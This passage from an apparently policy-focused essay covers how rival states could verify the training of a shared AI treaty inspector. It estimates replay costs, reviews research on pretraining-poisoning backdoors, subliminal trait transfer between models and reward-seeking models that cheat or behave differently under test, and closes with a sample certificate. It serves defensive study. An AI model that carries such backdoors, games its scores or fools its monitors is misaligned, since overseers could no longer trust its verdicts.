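Parties who compare hashes can't achieve the first figure in each cell today, because ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly. The first figures show how much they would save if repeatable training became as fast as ordinary training.

A full replay costs the same as a second run in these estimates. With two runs, each side needs a large cluster for weeks or months, while a verifier can spread a replay over whatever GPUs it has. But a replay needs the trainer's checkpoints. With 1,000 checkpoints, the 30-billion-parameter model would produce 300 terabytes, which would take almost three days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The frontier-scale model would produce 4 petabytes, which would take more than five weeks to send.

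Larger models also don't fit in a single GPU's memory. Open-1B's 16-gigabyte state fits easily on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes. The state of the 30-billion-parameter model would fill nearly half the memory of an eight-GPU machine, and that of the frontier-scale model would need at least seven such machines, before counting gradients and intermediate results. A replay program could load one layer at a time from disk, but it would run more slowly.

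### Spend on faster arithmetic before cutting the checks

The repeatability overhead accounts for most of each second figure in the table. Two repeatable runs take as much compute as 14 ordinary ones. Replaying 1% of the steps instead of doing a full second run reduces this to about seven, but misses a single false step 99% of the time.

Faster repeatable arithmetic would save more and give up nothing. Rhyner and colleagues' exact sums took 1.1 to 1.8 times as long as ordinary 4-bit training. If an overhead of 1.8 held for a whole run, two full runs would take 3.6 times as long as one ordinary run, or about half as long as a single unchecked run with Open-1B's overhead. But their tests lasted only 200 steps, and a 4-bit format may reduce the model's quality more than Open-1B's 8-bit format did. It would still make sense for two states to jointly fund a longer test before settling for a small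 sample.

A more efficient architecture would also help. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so N in the formula counts only the weights active for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights, about 2 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Before post-training, Snowball outperformed the older Marin 32B on the tests published with that model, and it used a tenth of the training computation.

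By the 6ND rule, pre-training Snowball took 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Repeating them would cost about $250,000 with ordinary software and $1.8 million with a sevenfold overhead, a ninth of the budget for the 30-billion model. The checkpoints don't shrink in proportion, because each contains all 67 billion weights and takes up about 670 gigabytes. Open-1B's overhead may not apply to Snowball, because Snowball is a mixture-of-experts model and Open-1B isn't. In such models, a rounding difference could also change which part of the network handles each token.

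### Costs outside the table

The fine-tuning budget assumes that the training texts already exist. Reinforcement learning would cost more because the model often has to generate many times more text than in the example. Even if this multiplied the cost by a hundred, two repeatable runs would cost only $140,000.

Rehearsals are a bigger expense for models trained from scratch. Open-1B's developers found one serious fault only after 116 billion tokens, 29% of the way through the planned run. A rehearsal of the same relative length would add about $4.6 million to the 30-billion model's budget. If the parties could not accept the loss in quality from 8-bit numbers, using the 16-bit version, with its slowdown of 8.8 to 12.2 times, would raise the price of one run from $15.8 million to $20–27 million.

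The table also leaves out staff, data preparation, storage and time lost to failures. These would matter most for the fine-tune, where preparing a few thousand labelled logs would cost more than the computing.

### Where states can afford full duplication

Replaying a sample of a fine-tuning run instead of the whole run saves only a few hundred dollars, so cost is no reason to check less than all of it. Each party can repeat the full training itself, and so can any other country that will rely on the inspector.

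Full duplication is also affordable for a 30-billion-parameter model. With today's overhead, each side would pay about $16 million and need 2,000 H100s for 109 days. For comparison, the British government's venture fund for AI startups is worth £500 million, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Even a charity can support training on this scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces that a model with 23 billion active weights will be trained on 18 trillion tokens, using GPU time donated by a foundation. By the 6ND rule, that run needs more than twice as many operations as the 30-billion-parameter model, though without the repeatability overhead.

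Some smaller states already have suitable machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. ITPro reports that the French company OVHcloud trained a model with 7 billion weights entirely on European supercomputers. The main difficulty for such states would be reserving thousands of GPUs for months. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU.

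Most states could not fully duplicate a frontier-scale training run with today's software. Each run would cost about $1 billion and occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. The United States and China could afford this, but they would have to divert the GPUs from other work, and a serious fault late in the run could force them to start again. If the overhead fell to 1.8, each side would pay $270 million and need the same number of GPUs for about five weeks, which is plausible for a major arms agreement.

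Until then, parties who want an inspector of that size would have to train it once and replay selected parts. Replaying the last tenth of pre-training would cost about $105 million with today's overhead, and replaying post-training would probably add much less. A false step early in the run would then most likely go undetected. Ten states could instead split the full replay for about $105 million each, but each would have to trust the other nine for 90% of the steps.

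## What a verified training run does not show

If State B replays every training step and every hash matches, it knows that the delivered weights came from the agreed recipe and nothing else, but not whether that recipe produces an honest or competent inspector. If one of the signed documents teaches the model to overlook a certain project, an exact replay produces a model that overlooks it too.

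Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B's final hash definitive proof that they trained the model exactly as declared. They also write that a few data points can add a backdoor, and that some biases are hard to detect until someone examines the relevant subject.

### Planted documents that both sides approved

A party that can't add data secretly can still propose it openly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Larger models received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens.

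The backdoor counted as successful if the phrase raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50. It failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected how well a given number of planted examples worked.

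A rule that limits each side to a small share of the data therefore gives little protection. The sample specification has 400 billion tokens of pre-training data, and 1% of that is nearly 10,000 times as much text as those 250 documents contain. Spot checks by human readers won't help much either. If all the documents in the data were of similar length, there would be about 240 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250.

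Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more specific behaviour. They planted documents in the pre-training data of three models and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted documents were meant to make the agent run an attacker's command whenever it met a trigger.

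The roughly 500,000 documents made up 0.1% of the text. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. These figures are for a trigger that looks like ordinary text from the target's own computers. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

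In a single run where Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500 documents, the rate for the rare string fell to 1.4%. So 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor. There appears to be no published estimate of how many documents it would take to make an inspector return "compliant" in response to a trigger.

### Hidden traits in text from another model

A careful reader who came across one of these documents might recognise it, but text generated by a model can pass on a trait without containing anything recognisable. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. A "teacher" model told to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more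 often than before. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. Their teacher reworded sentences without changing the meaning, and filters removed rewordings that strayed from the original. Training a student on the results raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins.

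More dangerous traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. In a second experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a player can win only by cheating. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token as well as from the text. With text alone, passing on the French backdoor took 50 times as much data, and the effect was weaker.

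The transfer often fails. Cloud and colleagues found none when teacher and student came from different base models, and Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this with a letter-counting skill. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns one constant shift in its internal values. The same shift has a different meaning in another model. Traits that such a shift could not produce did not transfer.

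Whether traits pass on also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues saw it happen only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect disappeared when training updated all the weights. An inspector's pre-training updates all the weights, so it is probably less vulnerable to the effect. But VeriLoRA's zero-knowledge proofs cover only LoRA, so parties who use them to keep post-training data secret would be choosing the riskier method for data that the verifier can't read.

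*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations also used tens of thousands of generated examples, far more than 250 documents. Even so, rivals can't treat a different base model as a safeguard. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a modified version of the effect that works whichever model produced the data and whichever model learns from them. It survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including having another model reword every example.

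### Rules for data that a rival contributes

The safest pre-training data is public text that an archive stored and hashed before anyone proposed the inspector. That text may contain planted documents, but nobody could have written them with this inspector in mind.

Post-training requires examples of breaches, and the party most likely to commit a given kind of breach gains the most from spoiling examples of it. Neither side should therefore be the only source of examples for any kind of breach. Staff from both sides should read every example, which is feasible for a few thousand logs.

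Reading model-generated text does not reveal traits hidden in it, so the simplest rule is to ban such text. If the parties have too few real logs and must generate some, they should jointly choose a generating model unrelated to the inspector's base model. They should put its weights, instructions and seeds in the manifest, and both should regenerate the text and compare it bit for bit. In the owl experiment, the trait came from an instruction to the teacher. If one side secretly gave the generator such an instruction, its text would not match the other side's. The comparison would not detect a trait that the published generator already had, so the parties should also test the generator itself, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

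For every file, the contributor should state:

- who wrote or recorded it, where and when
- the earliest date on which someone published its hash
- which programs or models filtered, translated or edited it
- for generated text, the model, its instructions and its seeds.

B can't always check these statements. If A submits a log and claims that a real machine recorded it, B can't be sure whether a model wrote it. Joint teams could avoid the problem by recording the logs themselves on machines that both sides have examined.

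### Why verification is still worth paying for

A full replay is useful to B even if A can plant a blind spot in the approved documents. Without the replay, B would also have to suspect secret data, altered code and weights that A edited by hand. Any fault in the weights that remains possible after a full replay must come from the signed material, unless it comes from flaws in equipment that both sides use. B has a copy of the signed material and can keep searching it for years.

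Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the documents first, and the defender can then examine the data and the finished model. The manifest also records who contributed each file, so a planted document remains as evidence against its contributor.

The parties can also train again without a disputed file. They should replace it with neutral text of the same length, so that every other document stays in its place, and keep the same seeds and settings. If the suspicious behaviour disappears, the file probably caused it, but they should repeat the comparison with other seeds because any change to the data alters all later weights. Both sides can then install the model trained without the file, and B doesn't need to prove that A meant harm. At the prices estimated earlier, repeating the fine-tuning run would cost about $700, and training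 the 30-billion-parameter model again would cost about $16 million.

Finding out which documents to remove is harder. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. In one model, removing the highest-scoring examples suppressed a hidden preference for dogs but had much less effect on a preference for elephants. They could not explain why. Rivals would do better to leave out everything one side contributed than to search for individual examples.

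This reply assumes that B can read the data. If A's logs stay secret, B cannot search them or judge which ones to dispute. This is a strong reason to keep the secret part of the data small.

### Faults that nobody planted

Honest training on honest data can also produce a bad inspector. Nief and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour far outside it. Models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave generally, and some trained on outdated names for birds answered as if they lived in an earlier century. An inspector's post-training is also narrow, so testers should examine more than its verdicts on logs.

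Blind spots can come from accidents in the data. Suppose one office writes all the sample breaches, and its computers stamp them with the same time zone. The inspector may learn to look for the time zone instead of the breach. It would then score perfectly on test logs from the same office and miss real breaches in logs from elsewhere. The test logs should therefore come from people who had no part in preparing the training data.

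An inspector may also behave differently when it is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues describe a *reward seeker*, a model that behaves well in most ordinary use but cheats on tasks where cheating can raise its score. In the chess experiment, the original model tried to cheat in about one game in nine, which shows that some tendency to cheat can exist without any tampering. An inspector that learns from scores could pick up habits that raise its score but are useless in real inspections. To check for this, both sides could agree to hide artificial breaches in live logs at unannounced times and have people re-examine a random share of the logs that the inspector passed.

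Small differences between test conditions and actual use can hide a fault. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when it received the same standing instructions as in training. The figure was 13.0% without instructions and 0.9% with different ones. Testers should use the exact standing instructions and message format that the inspector will receive on site.

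### From the certified hash to the running inspector

A certificate applies to one file, and a site could still run a different one, as Aguirre and Millet warned. Comparing hashes at each site is not quite enough to prevent this, because A controls the machines at its own site and could show the certified file's hash while running a different file.

B can test whether A is running the certified model by sending a challenge log to A's site, fixing the random draws, and comparing the answer with the one from B's own copy. If the inspector's answers are exactly repeatable, a single different token shows that something has changed. A might run the certified model only for challenges, so the challenges have to look like ordinary work. A stronger arrangement is to load and run the inspector on a machine that both sides guard.

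An inspector trained as agreed will still give wrong answers if it is given the wrong input. If A leaves out the logs that show a violation, even a perfect inspector will report that the rest are compliant. Verified training can't prevent this, so the agreement needs separate checks that the logs are complete.

Any change to the weights, the number format, the standing instructions or the software that runs the model should end the certificate. An update needs its own short specification, which starts from the last certified hash and uses new seeds. The verifier can usually replay the entire update.

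The parties must also repeat the behaviour tests, because later training can bring out a fault that was already there. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor hardly showed after pre-training but appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught the models the format of their tasks. In the largest model, the ordinary-looking trigger then activated it 92.0% of the time. If the inspector needs an urgent repair, the parties should return to an earlier certified version or use human inspectors until they have verified the repaired one.

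### A sample certificate

The certificate below continues the fictional example in which State A trains the inspector and State B verifies it. Pre-training in this example took 100,000 steps, and B had the resources to replay only some of them. Without the last column, readers would assume that B had checked everything.

| Subject | What the parties did | Result and confidence | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
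| Identity of the data | B hashed all 12,400 files and compared every declared batch with the manifest. | All match. | Whether A really used the declared batches in steps that B did not replay |
| Content of the data | B's staff read all 6,000 post-training examples and 10,000 random pre-training documents. | They found nothing suspicious. They had about a 1% chance of seeing one of 250 planted pre-training documents. | The other pre-training documents, and hidden traits in text of uncertain origin |
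| Software | Both states built the program from the signed source code. | The builds match. | Closed libraries, firmware and chips |
| Starting weights | Both states computed them from the joint seed. | The hashes match. | Errors in a generator that both states used |
| Pre-training, steps 1 to 90,000 | B replayed 1,000 random steps exactly, drawn after A had committed to its record. | All match. B had a 95% chance of catching 270 or more false steps, but only a 1.1% chance of catching a single one. | 89,000 steps |
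| Pre-training, last 10,000 steps | B replayed every step exactly. | All match, which rules out false steps unless both sides' equipment has the same flaw. | Flaws in shared equipment |
| Post-training, 2,000 steps | B replayed every step and regenerated every logged answer. | All match, with the same reservation. | Whether the human labels are correct |
| Behaviour | A separate team tested the final file on 3,000 new logs, 300 of them with breaches, under the standing instructions used on site. | The inspector found all 300. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1% of similar breaches. | Unknown triggers, other kinds of breach, and behaviour outside tests |
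| Installed file | Both states compared hashes at both sites, and each sent the other's site 200 disguised challenge logs. | All hashes and answers match. | Whether each site shows the inspector all its logs |
| Validity | Both states signed for this file, its standing instructions and its software. | The certificate ends with any change to these. | Later versions |
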